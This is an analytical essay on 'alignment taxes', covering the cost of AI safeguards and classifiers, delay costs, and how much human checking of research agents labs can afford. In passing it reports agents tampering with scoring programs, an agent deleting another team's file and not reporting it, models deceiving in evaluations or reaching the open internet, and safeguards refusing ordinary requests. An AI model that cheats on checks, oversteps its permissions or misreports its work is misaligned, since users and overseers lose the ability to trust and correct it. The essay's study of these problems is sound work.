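The offer supports Leike in one respect, because most of Terra and Luna's gain came at rivals' expense. They gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's traffic, while other labs lost 5.3 points. The elasticities are less reliable. Terra and Luna had launched less than three weeks before the offer, so their use would have grown anyway. After the offer ended and the price doubled, daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer, which no simple theory of price would predict. The customers may also be unusual, since OpenRouter handles a tiny share of OpenAI's total usage, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis in 杨's *GPT-5.6 Sol独家限时半价，SemiAnalysis解读*.

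A 10% tax on computing also need not raise the price by 10%. Suppose a job sells for $10 and costs the lab $5 to run, so the tax adds 50 cents. If the lab absorbs the tax, its profit on each job falls 10%, from $5 to $4.50. If the lab passes it on, the price rises 5%. With elasticities between 1.11 and 1.9, the lab then loses 5 to 9% of its sales and the same share of its profit, which is a real loss but hardly a prohibitive one. However, these estimates mostly cover what customers do within days or weeks, and Leike's claim was about the long run, when a firm has time to rewrite its software for another model.

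Consumers may be more sensitive to price than firms are. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of these, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would switch to a rival company, and 14.5% would give up AI altogether. If they all did as they said, ChatGPT would lose about a quarter of its revenue from them, or more, depending on the price of the cheaper plan. People often say they will cancel subscriptions and then keep them, so this estimate is probably an upper limit.

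The tolerable tax also depends on what the customer uses the model for. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers chose models close to the most capable available, while people translating text chose much weaker ones and paid about 17 cents per million input tokens. A safeguard that made a model slightly worse at hard problems would probably bother the programmers most, while the translators would care more about one that raised the price.

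### What safeguards cost per request

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one of the company's product safeguards, a pair of smaller AI models that guard a larger one. One reads the user's request and the other reads the answer as the larger model writes it. Either can block the exchange if it appears to help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. The pair added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

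A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the first system. An overhead of roughly a quarter was enough to be a problem. This is some of the best evidence for Leike's claim, since it comes from a developer that wanted the safeguard to work.

The Anthropic team then replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which worked better but cost about 50% more. To reduce the cost, they put a classifier that costs about a third as much in front of it. This first classifier reads all exchanges and sends about 10% of them on to the expensive one. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average exchange costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three quarters of it for the first check. Together with newer classifier models and other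 engineering, the two-stage design made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier.

The largest further saving came from probes. These are simple formulas that take numbers the large model has already computed while writing its answer and estimate whether the exchange is harmful, so they cost almost nothing to run. With a probe as the first check, and a probe combined with a classifier as the second, the whole system cost about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. That would reduce the original 23.7% to 23.7 × 1.5 / 40, or about 0.9% of the cost of running the model. This figure is rough because the systems in the two papers guarded different models.

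Refusals fell to 0.05% of traffic, or about 500 in a million conversations, where the first system would have added 3,800. Some of those 500 may be correct, so wrongful refusals may be rarer still. But refusals probably aren't spread evenly across users. A vaccine researcher may be refused every week, unlike someone planning a holiday, who never will be. Extra computing won't get the researcher an answer.

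A lab can reduce this tax by sending sensitive requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Suppose the safeguards divert 2% of requests and the weaker model needs three attempts to match the stronger one. By Leike's measure, the performance tax is 0.02 × (3 − 1), or 4%, and less if the weaker model is cheaper to run. For a customer whose requests are nearly all diverted, the tax is close to 200%, if the weaker model can do the work at all.

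Overheads of this size are small compared with other changes in the market. In July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that improvements to low-level code helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. A saving of that size would just offset the 23.7% overhead of the first classifiers (0.8 × 1.237 = 0.99).

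A lab can't always absorb the cost of safeguards when its other costs fall, because its rivals' costs are falling too and customers compare current prices. Woolf notes that without the 80% cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on quality for the money. A lab in that position has already committed its savings to lower prices, so it can't spend them on safeguards.

Such classifiers are also among the cheapest forms of oversight, because they look for a narrow class of harmful content. Reading and judging every step an agent takes could double the cost of a job, a tax about a hundred times as large as the 0.9%. If a lab passed that on by doubling its price, it would lose 54 to 73% of its usage at elasticities between 1.11 and 1.9. Leike's pessimism seems right for a tax this large, even if 10% is too low a threshold.

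### What a delay costs

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with the safeguards described above. Ordinary customers waited about two months for a model of that ability. Anthropic had a commercial reason to end the wait. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually holds the top position for only a few months, so a two-month delay can use up much of that lead. The loss is smaller if no competitor releases a comparable model during the delay.

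OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a shorter delay. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the US government's request, it was starting with a preview for a small group of trusted partners (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenRouter dates the launch of the three GPT-5.6 models to 9 July, thirteen days later. Pauses in training can also delay a release, before customers know to expect it.

A delay that a government asks of every lab does less competitive harm than one a lab chooses alone. Labs still lose sales, but not to a rival that released without waiting.

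### Do buyers pay for safety?

The first evidence against Leike's argument comes from his own work on InstructGPT, where the training that made the model safer also made it more appealing to customers. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a far larger GPT-3. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers also preferred it to a pretrained model of similar size, and would probably have done so even if OpenAI had used much more computing on the pretrained model's answers.

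Some alignment researchers conclude that the field should look for more methods like this, which make models both safer and more useful. Every lab would have to adopt such a method to stay competitive, so nobody would need to persuade the labs or regulate them.

Critics reply that the comparison with a pretrained model proves little. A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor safe, so training it to follow them will improve both its usefulness and its safety. InstructGPT's successors also learned to refuse some requests, and a company could leave out that training. Some labs give their own staff "helpful-only" versions without it. The market rewards safety training that also makes a model more useful, and the dispute is about how much of it does.

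Commercial demand for safe behavior probably extends further for agents than it did for chatbots. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Even a firm with no interest in AI safety would object to that. The more unsupervised work a firm gives its agents, the more it needs them to do the job they were given, stay within their permissions and report what they did.

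Buyers seem willing to pay for safety. Users of Claude Code paid for the automatic review of its actions until Anthropic dropped the charge in August 2026. *State of AI* concludes that firms seem insensitive to price when they buy "trusted frontier models", and cites Claude Sonnet 4, which was heavily used at $1.94 per million tokens. But the study measured prices and usage, not trust, so these customers may have chosen Claude because they thought it wrote the best code.

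Commercial models differ widely in how well they behave. The security company Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks and counted how often they cheated, for instance by tampering with the program that scored them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the results over 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that the company ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

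Two models on the market cheat in more than half of their runs, which suggests that many buyers can't see the cheating or use the models for work in which it doesn't matter. Otherwise such models ought to be hard to sell. Buyers had little information about cheating until Gray Swan published its comparison at the start of December 2026. A fair test of how much customers care will be whether they now stop using the lowest-ranked models.

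The same figures also suggest that good behaviour isn't prohibitively expensive. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies remain competitive. Google's models vary widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that cheats less also finishes more of the work its user wanted, so part of this improvement may have had a negative tax. The tracker can't show how much the developers spent to achieve it.

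### If every lab had to pay

Leike assumes that nobody enforces a common safety standard. If a regulator did, customers could not switch to a cheaper, less careful rival, so the smaller, market-wide elasticity would apply. The question would then be how much service customers should give up.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. A lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. A regulator can move compute into safety research, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have had in that time, or about two months' worth. Gan chose that limit as an input to the model, so it isn't evidence of what customers would tolerate.

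Taking the computing from customers, and taking more of it early on, cuts the chance of people losing control of AI from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. These numbers depend on assumptions about risk that nobody can currently check. The model is more reliable in comparing whether customers or capability research should give up the computing. Taking it from customers doesn't delay better models, whereas taking it from capability research delays both those models and the day when the lab finishes its research and can give customers the computing that the research used.

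In Gan's baseline, a lab loses less by taking computing for safety from customers than from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of its computing once the research is over. Below that share, capability research should contribute too. The answer also depends on how the lab initially divides its computing. Gan cites one leading lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a division like that, the lab in Gan's model loses less by taking the computing from capability research.

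## Why might alignment research bear a tax that a product cannot?

Leike thought a 10% performance tax might be too much for a product. In the same essay he suggested that AI systems doing alignment research might bear a tax a hundred or even a thousand times as large. His argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* comes to this:

1. AI systems that do alignment research don't compete with other AI systems for customers.
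2. Labs ought to share what alignment research finds, because everyone benefits from safer AI.
3. The research is cheap to begin with, compared either with the cost of developing the next AI system or with what humanity could raise for it.
4. So a 10-fold or even 100-fold performance tax on the research could be acceptable.

A 10-fold tax is a tax of 1,000%, so work that would have cost $1 million costs $11 million. Leike qualifies his conclusion with "depending on how the numbers shake out" and considers two possibilities for those numbers.

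### If every generation needs its own alignment work

Each new generation of AI systems, such as GPT-3 after GPT-2, may need a fixed amount of alignment work. If that work would cost a share s of the system's development cost without a tax, a tax of T raises the share to s × (1 + T). Leike uses 1% for s and 1,000% for T, which gives 1% × 11 = 11%. For a $1 billion model, a lab would spend $110 million on alignment work instead of $10 million.

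The result depends heavily on the starting share:

| Cost of alignment work before tax, as a share of development cost | After a 10-fold tax | After a 100-fold tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 11% | 101% |
| 6% | 66% | 606% |
| 10% | 110% | 1,010% |

At a starting share of 6%, close to the measured share at one leading lab, a 10-fold tax makes alignment work cost two thirds as much as developing the system. At a starting share of 10%, the same tax makes it cost more than the system. A 100-fold tax is too much even at Leike's figure of 1%, unless a lab is willing to double its spending.

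These figures assume that the tax multiplies the whole cost of the research. Having a second model check an agent's reasoning multiplies the cost of running the agent, but not the cost of the training runs it starts. Suppose the 6% consists of 2% for running agents and 4% for their experiments. A 10-fold tax on the agents alone would raise the total to 2% × 11 + 4% = 26%. The total would be 66% if the lab also had to repeat each experiment ten more times.

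A product can't absorb a tax like this because the lab would pay it on every request. In research, the performance tax on the agents becomes part of the development tax on the next model, and the lab pays it once. Suppose the lab spends $5 billion on computing to serve the $1 billion model to customers. The 10-fold tax on $10 million of alignment work adds $100 million, the same amount that a performance tax of only 2% would add to the finished product.

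### How the tax compounds

Leike's calculation works only if the tax on the next generation isn't much higher than the tax on the current one. Agents from one generation help to align the next, so if each generation of safe agents is less efficient than the last, the cost of alignment work keeps growing. Suppose alignment work would equal 1% of development cost without safety measures, and those measures multiply its cost by 11 in the first generation, with the multiplier doubling each generation after that. By the fifth generation, alignment work costs 176% of development cost. If the multiplier grew elevenfold each generation instead, the work would cost 11%, then 121%, then 1,331%.

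Rising development costs can offset this. If the multiplier grows by a factor m per generation, development cost grows by a factor g, and the work before tax costs the same each time, the share is multiplied by m/g each generation. If the multiplier doubles and development cost triples each generation, 11% falls to about 7% and then 5%. In practice, the work before tax probably gets more expensive too, because the same experiment costs more on a larger model. But alignment research may find cheaper ways to oversee the next generation, which would shrink the tax.

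Mistakes can also pass from one generation of agents to the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation gathers the evidence that the next is safe, and argues that this evidence could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. A bigger computing budget would not obviously make that evidence more reliable.

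### If one solution would last

Alternatively, a fixed amount of work might be enough to find a method for aligning AI systems however capable they become. Leike treats the cost of this work as a one-time development tax on advanced AI in general, rather than on today's products, which don't need such a method. If the discovery costs X dollars after tax, and humanity can raise Y dollars before it is too late, all that matters is whether Y is greater than X.

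Suppose the discovery would cost $1 billion before tax and humanity could raise $200 billion (Y). A 10-fold tax brings the cost to $11 billion and a 100-fold tax brings it to $101 billion, so the project succeeds either way. Leike concludes that the tax matters little to the outcome unless the cost before tax is "very close to Y".

That is true of small taxes but not of the large ones he has in mind. With a 10-fold tax, the project fails if the cost before tax is more than an eleventh of Y, or about 9%. With a 100-fold tax, the threshold is about 1%. A discovery that would have cost $20 billion, a tenth of what humanity could raise in this example, would cost $220 billion after a 10-fold tax, so it would never happen.

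Nobody knows how much such a discovery would cost, so a tax also lowers the chance of affording it. Suppose the cost before tax is between $1 million and $1 trillion, and is equally likely to fall within each of the six factors of ten in that range. If humanity can raise $100 billion, the chance of success is 83% with no tax, 66% with a 10-fold tax and 50% with a 100-fold tax. The range is invented, and a wider one would make the tax matter less. Still, avoiding the tax in this example raises the chance of success by 17 or 33 percentage points, which makes it more than the "cost-saving exercise" Leike describes.

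Alignment may need both one major solution and continuing work. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on dangerous technologies in general, distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from "ongoing" ones. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, while computer security has to keep up with new kinds of attack. Many problems are a mixture, with one major solution and a smaller amount of work that never ends. The essay therefore treats the necessary tax as varying with capability, usually rising to a peak before it settles at a long-run level. On this view, a lab might be unable to bear the peak even if the average tax is low. The author expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, which is later than the human-level researchers Leike wants to build.

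### A lower bar than a product

An agent that needs a hundred times the usual computing might still be useful, for a reason Leike had explained earlier in 2022. He proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. He meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. People would only have to build that system, which would then help them solve the rest of the problem.

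This system could fall short in ways that customers would not accept. It would not need to outperform the best human experts, use the open internet or act in the outside world. It could also withhold some of its knowledge, as long as it sometimes produced something useful. Leike thought it was easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to have one, so he imagined generating a hundred ideas, or a million, and keeping the best.

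Keeping the best of 100 ideas is a performance tax of 9,900%, close to the 100-fold tax in his later argument. A customer who has to read 99 bad answers to find a good one will cancel the subscription, but a research team may be delighted with the one good idea. This calculation leaves out the time needed to choose. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each idea, judging a hundred takes about 17 hours, and judging a million takes more than 80 years of full-time work.

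Some people who might have preferred to do the research themselves supported the proposal. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's idea, one respondent wrote that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing it directly. The two also overlap, since working hard on alignment is a good way to learn how to automate it.

The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes OpenAI's plan to put this proposal into practice. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever aimed to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to work out, within four years, how to align superintelligent AI.

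### When computing cannot buy back time

Leike argued that alignment research can bear a performance tax, but not delay. If alignment research falls behind AI capabilities, labs would have to slow down or pause, which he called a very difficult coordination problem. He therefore wanted researchers to focus on reducing development and time-to-deployment taxes, and to start early.

However, a performance tax can cause delay. On the same number of machines, a 10-fold tax turns a three-week project into a 33-week one. A lab with eleven times as many machines can avoid the delay if the extra work can run in parallel, as with eleven separate attempts at the same problem, which finish about as soon as one would.

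More machines don't shorten the wait when an agent has to stop for a check. Suppose a fifth of a project has to happen in sequence, and every part takes eleven times as long as before on the same machines. With eleven times the machines, the project still takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 times as long. Process supervision often causes such waits, because each step can't start until an overseer has approved the one before it. A large part of its tax is then the kind that Leike thought research could not ignore.

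How much delay a lab can accept depends on its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible lab that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The lab would eventually stop making its AI more capable and use most of its lead for safety work. A lab with a six-month lead could accept one month of work taking three months, but not eleven.

According to the roadmap, the lab should usually pause late, because more capable AI gets more safety work done in each month of the pause. A safety tax is therefore more harmful if it means using an older or weaker model. Extra computing may not make up for the lost capability, and the lab would use up its lead with a model that is less useful for research.

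AI may also become able to help with alignment research too late. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI may automate capability research well before it automates science more broadly. By the time AI can help with alignment, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, may have used up much of the time that alignment research needed. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what a lab should do if it has no time left. Rushing to hand the work to AI systems is probably the best remaining strategy, but it poses "huge risks", and buying more time would be much better.

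If AI labs slowed down together, each could let its alignment research take longer without losing its lead. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over extinction risks, though such a call is still some way from an agreement.

### Why the argument stops at alignment research

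None of Leike's premises holds for capability research. Its results go into products that compete for customers, labs have good reason to keep them secret, and the work is a large part of the development cost. Suppose capability research makes up half of that cost. A 10% tax on it would add 5% to the total, as much as a 500% tax on alignment research that makes up 1% of it. A 10-fold tax would raise capability research from 50% of the original development cost to 550%. Alignment and capability research both happen inside the lab, so internal use alone does not make a large tax bearable.

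A lab may struggle to tax alignment research alone, because its other work uses the same agents, code and pool of computing. It can have a second model check the agents' steps on alignment projects only. But if it trains agents with a method like MONA, which rewards only steps that an overseer approves in advance, the training affects every project that uses the model. To confine those effects to alignment research, the lab would have to train and maintain a separate model, which is a development tax.

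Leike recognised the overlap when he proposed his minimal viable product. Most of the hours in experimental alignment research go on the same tasks as other machine learning research, so an agent that speeds up one will probably speed up the other, perhaps by more. He thought labs would automate machine learning research anyway, in which case building an automated alignment researcher would not change the overall pace much. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* accepts the overlap but warns that shared progress may produce dangerous, unaligned systems first, because they are far easier to build than aligned ones.

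Some alignment research directly improves products, as the work on InstructGPT did. This gives a lab a commercial reason both to do the research and to keep the results secret. In May 2026 the researcher Daniel Tan suggested that labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models. The incentive is plausible, but he offers little evidence beyond a sparse Anthropic blog post about how the company shapes Claude's motivations.

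Labs do publish some of this work. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) came with public code and benchmarks for agents that reduce faults such as deception in a model while largely preserving its general capability.

Leike's premise about sharing concerns what labs ought to do. A lab can afford the 11% in his example without sharing anything. Secrecy is more harmful if the goal is one lasting solution, because several labs may then pay for the same discovery, each with only its own money.

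Sharing the results may not be enough either. The roadmap warns that competitors who are racing hard won't adopt an alignment method that is expensive to use, so even expensive research has to produce methods that are cheap to use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly says developers are more likely to use safety methods that are simple to implement and do little harm to a model's capabilities. Its method adds synthetic data to a model's existing training data and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The market therefore still limits alignment research indirectly, by limiting which results labs will use.

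### What Leike has written since

Leike later moved to Anthropic. During 2025 the behaviour of new reasoning models made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. Some of these models cheated on programming tests or deceived people in evaluations. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo "didn't age well", because fairly simple changes to training had made later models behave much better.

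He now thinks the automated alignment researcher is "in sight". By his account, Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and ran many standard experiments with little help. Models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also passed the team's interview on generating research ideas. The goal is still to build a researcher about as good as people and let it work out how to align superintelligence. But he now wants people to trust this researcher more than they trust themselves, a higher standard than he set for the minimal viable product in 2022.

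The essay uses similar reasoning, though it doesn't return to the argument about taxes. Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where success is difficult to measure. One such task is judging which research is worth doing. He suggests that if agents lack that judgement, a lab could let them try many ideas, including ones a better researcher would reject, and filter the findings afterwards. It could also have them replicate the most interesting results many times. Both suggestions use extra computing power to make up for a weakness in the agent, much as a lab would to offset a performance tax.

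This works best where a lab can measure progress, as Anthropic could in its project on weak models supervising strong ones. Leike (2026) wrote in April that most alignment research can't be measured that way, and that evaluating it takes research taste. His team had assigned its agents to the supervision project because progress there might let them work on fuzzier problems later.

*Alignment is not solved* also reports an informal poll from around November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If the tools were worth that much, checks that took more than four to ten hours of each researcher's 40-hour week would have cancelled the benefit. The limit is probably higher now because agents do much more, but a team can still run out of staff time long before a 10-fold increase in computing becomes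 a problem.

Leike is optimistic, but he warns that AI may soon improve much faster, leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence. Some of his colleagues sound less hopeful. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

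### How large a tax the argument still supports

Suppose a lab will spend at most a share b of a model's development cost on alignment work. If the work would take a share s before the tax, the earlier formula gives the largest tax the lab can bear as T = b/s − 1. With b at 20%, that is 1,900% when s is 1%, 233% when s is 6%, and 100% when s is 10%. All three are far above the 10% that Leike feared would make a product fail. A 100-fold tax is affordable only if s is below about 0.2%, or if one lasting solution would cost, before the tax, less than about a hundredth of what humanity can raise.

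Leike's argument therefore holds while alignment research is still a small part of development cost and the lab can cover the tax mostly with parallel computing. The agents must also remain capable enough to do the research and finish it before the lab needs the results. Over several generations, the tax can't keep growing faster than development budgets. Even then, the extra computing is worth buying only if someone can tell which of the agents' results are good.

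## How much human supervision does internal research need, and how much is there?

Telling good results from bad takes researchers' time, and a lab can't add experienced researchers as quickly as it can add computing power. Researchers' time therefore limits how much agent work a lab can oversee, even if the lab is willing to accept a large safety tax.

### The supervision-time budget

Suppose each supervisor's agents do A hours of work a day, a person needs c minutes to check each agent-hour, and the supervisor has H minutes a day for checking. Checking everything would take A × c minutes, so the share of the work that a person can check is at most

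H / (A × c)

or 100% if that comes to more than 1.

For example, let A be 40, c be 12 and H be 120. A full check would take 480 minutes, or eight hours. The supervisor has two hours, so they can check only 25% of the work. If the lab doubles the number of agents, that share falls to 12.5%. To keep it at 25%, the supervisor would have to spend four hours a day checking, or check each agent-hour in six minutes.

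OpenAI's figures show how quickly A can grow. OpenAI compared the total running time of the agents in its research organisation with the hours its staff worked. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours. In October, the average was about 46.

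Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which people monitor hundreds to thousands of agents only by exception. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes his view that Anthropic is one step short of that stage and "pushing toward" it.

The table applies the formula to these cases, keeping the assumptions of 12 minutes per agent-hour and two hours a day for checking.

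| Case | Agent-hours per person per day | Time to check everything | Share checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before June 2026 | under 8 | under 1.6 hours | 100% |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 24.8 | 5 hours | 40% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46 | 9.2 hours | 22% |
| One person with 500 agents running for eight hours | 4,000 | 800 hours | 0.25% |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's researchers could have checked all of their agents' work in the spring but only about a fifth of it by the autumn. The true shares may be quite different, because the running time includes agents that other agents started, and an hour of running time might produce a thousand lines of new code or a short note that a training run is going well.

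Use also varies widely around these averages. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400 and the largest bills $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If agent-hours rise in line with spending, a researcher with a $23,000 daily bill and the usual two hours for checking can check only about a tenth of the share that the median researcher can.

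Checking all 46 agent-hours would require a researcher to read for more than nine hours a day, which is a bigger obstacle than the cost. If a researcher's time is worth $300 an hour, the checking would cost $2,760 a day, a tax of about 115% on the median researcher's $2,400 of agent work. That tax could be affordable if alignment research were a small enough part of a model's development cost.

### Steering takes time too

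Agents need people to intervene in tasks as well as check their work. OpenAI found that in the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain.

Someone who intervenes is paying attention but may not understand the work. For example, a researcher can see an error message and tell the agent to try again without looking at the code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore describe the intervention rate as no more than the closest proxy for understanding among the figures that labs publish.

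Agents free some staff time, but staff don't automatically spend it on checking. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped its sessions and used the time to improve other systems. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Checking would then compete for researchers' time with choosing research directions and interpreting results, the tasks they are least likely to neglect.

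Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) treats the ability to oversee agents and intervene in their actions separately from the share of research that AI leads. Claude led 26% of research and development in August, but we can infer little from that figure about how closely anyone watched the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise such work and approve the output without understanding it.

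Delegation between agents makes supervision harder. Anthropic tracks oversight partly because agents pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). A researcher who gives one instruction may be responsible for dozens of jobs that no person specified. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and monitor measures like these. The evaluators could tell the public how much checking goes on, but they would do little of the daily checking.

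### A ceiling on speed

Human checking also limits how much time agents can save. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking an agent's version takes one hour. Even if the agent finishes instantly, the person still spends that hour, so the agent can cut human time by at most a factor of ten. If the check takes two hours, the limit is a factor of five.

Failures keep the actual gain well below the ceiling. Let v be the time needed for checking, as a fraction of the time a person would need for the whole task, and let s be the agent's success rate. If a person has to redo every failed task from scratch, the average human time per task is v + (1 − s), and the speed-up is

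1 / (v + 1 − s)

OpenAI's estimated success rates for coding agents vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. The table sets v at 10%.

| Work | Success rate | Speed-up with checking | Speed-up without checking |
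|---|---|---|---|
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46% | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.2× | 4.8× |
| An agent that never fails | 100% | 10× | no limit |

Checking adds about 13% to the human time for the serving code, but 48% for monitoring training runs, because so little other human work is left there. So as agents become more reliable, a fixed amount of checking feels more like a tax and finds problems less often.

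These speed-ups are rough estimates. Many failed tasks need only a little human help, so the true speed-ups are higher. The last column also assumes that failures are obvious without checking, which is reasonable when a program crashes but not when an experiment runs smoothly and supports the wrong conclusion.

### Steps, results or a sample

A supervisor with limited time can look closely at a little of the work or briefly at all of it. Suppose the supervisor has two hours a day to review 40 agent-hours of work. Reading an agent's steps takes 12 minutes per agent-hour, and looking only at the result takes two. The supervisor can check every result in 80 minutes and have 40 minutes left, or use the full two hours to read the steps of a quarter of the work.

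Checking results misses faulty methods that produce acceptable results. Uesato and colleagues found such faults even in primary-school arithmetic, and a research agent has many more ways to get a good result with a faulty method. For example, it might tune a method on the test data or drop the runs that failed.

Reading the steps of a random sample of jobs can reveal those faults, but the chance of finding one depends on how often it occurs. If a supervisor reads a share f of the jobs and a fault is present in n of them, the chance of seeing it is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 25%, the supervisor has a 94% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in ten jobs, but only a 25% chance if it occurs in one. Sampling is therefore a good way to find an agent's bad habits, but it can easily miss a rare, serious mistake.

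The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how Anthropic searched that many records of its models' work to find four models that had reached the open internet. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 8 million hours, or some 4,000 working years, to read them all. Reading a random 1% would still have taken 40 working years, and if only four transcripts mattered, the sample would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

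The methods also differ in when they catch a problem. If an agent needs approval for each step, a person can stop a harmful step before it happens, but the agent has to wait. Checking a sample at the end of the week avoids the wait but finds that week's problems only after they have occurred. Anthropic accepted a delay for some of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. When most of the training resumed, some of these environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

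A lab can also combine the methods. If glancing at results takes one minute per agent-hour, the supervisor in the example can glance at every result in 40 minutes and use the other 80 to read the steps of about 17% of the work. That is a third less than if the supervisor only read steps, but every job gets at least some attention.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

The best evidence on how organisations respond when reviewers run short of time comes from a medium-sized software company, not an AI lab. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone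 merges it.

The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to other developers at the firm whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, most of which came as developers got more experience with the tools. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the data can't show whether AI caused it.

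Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

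The change looks different in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

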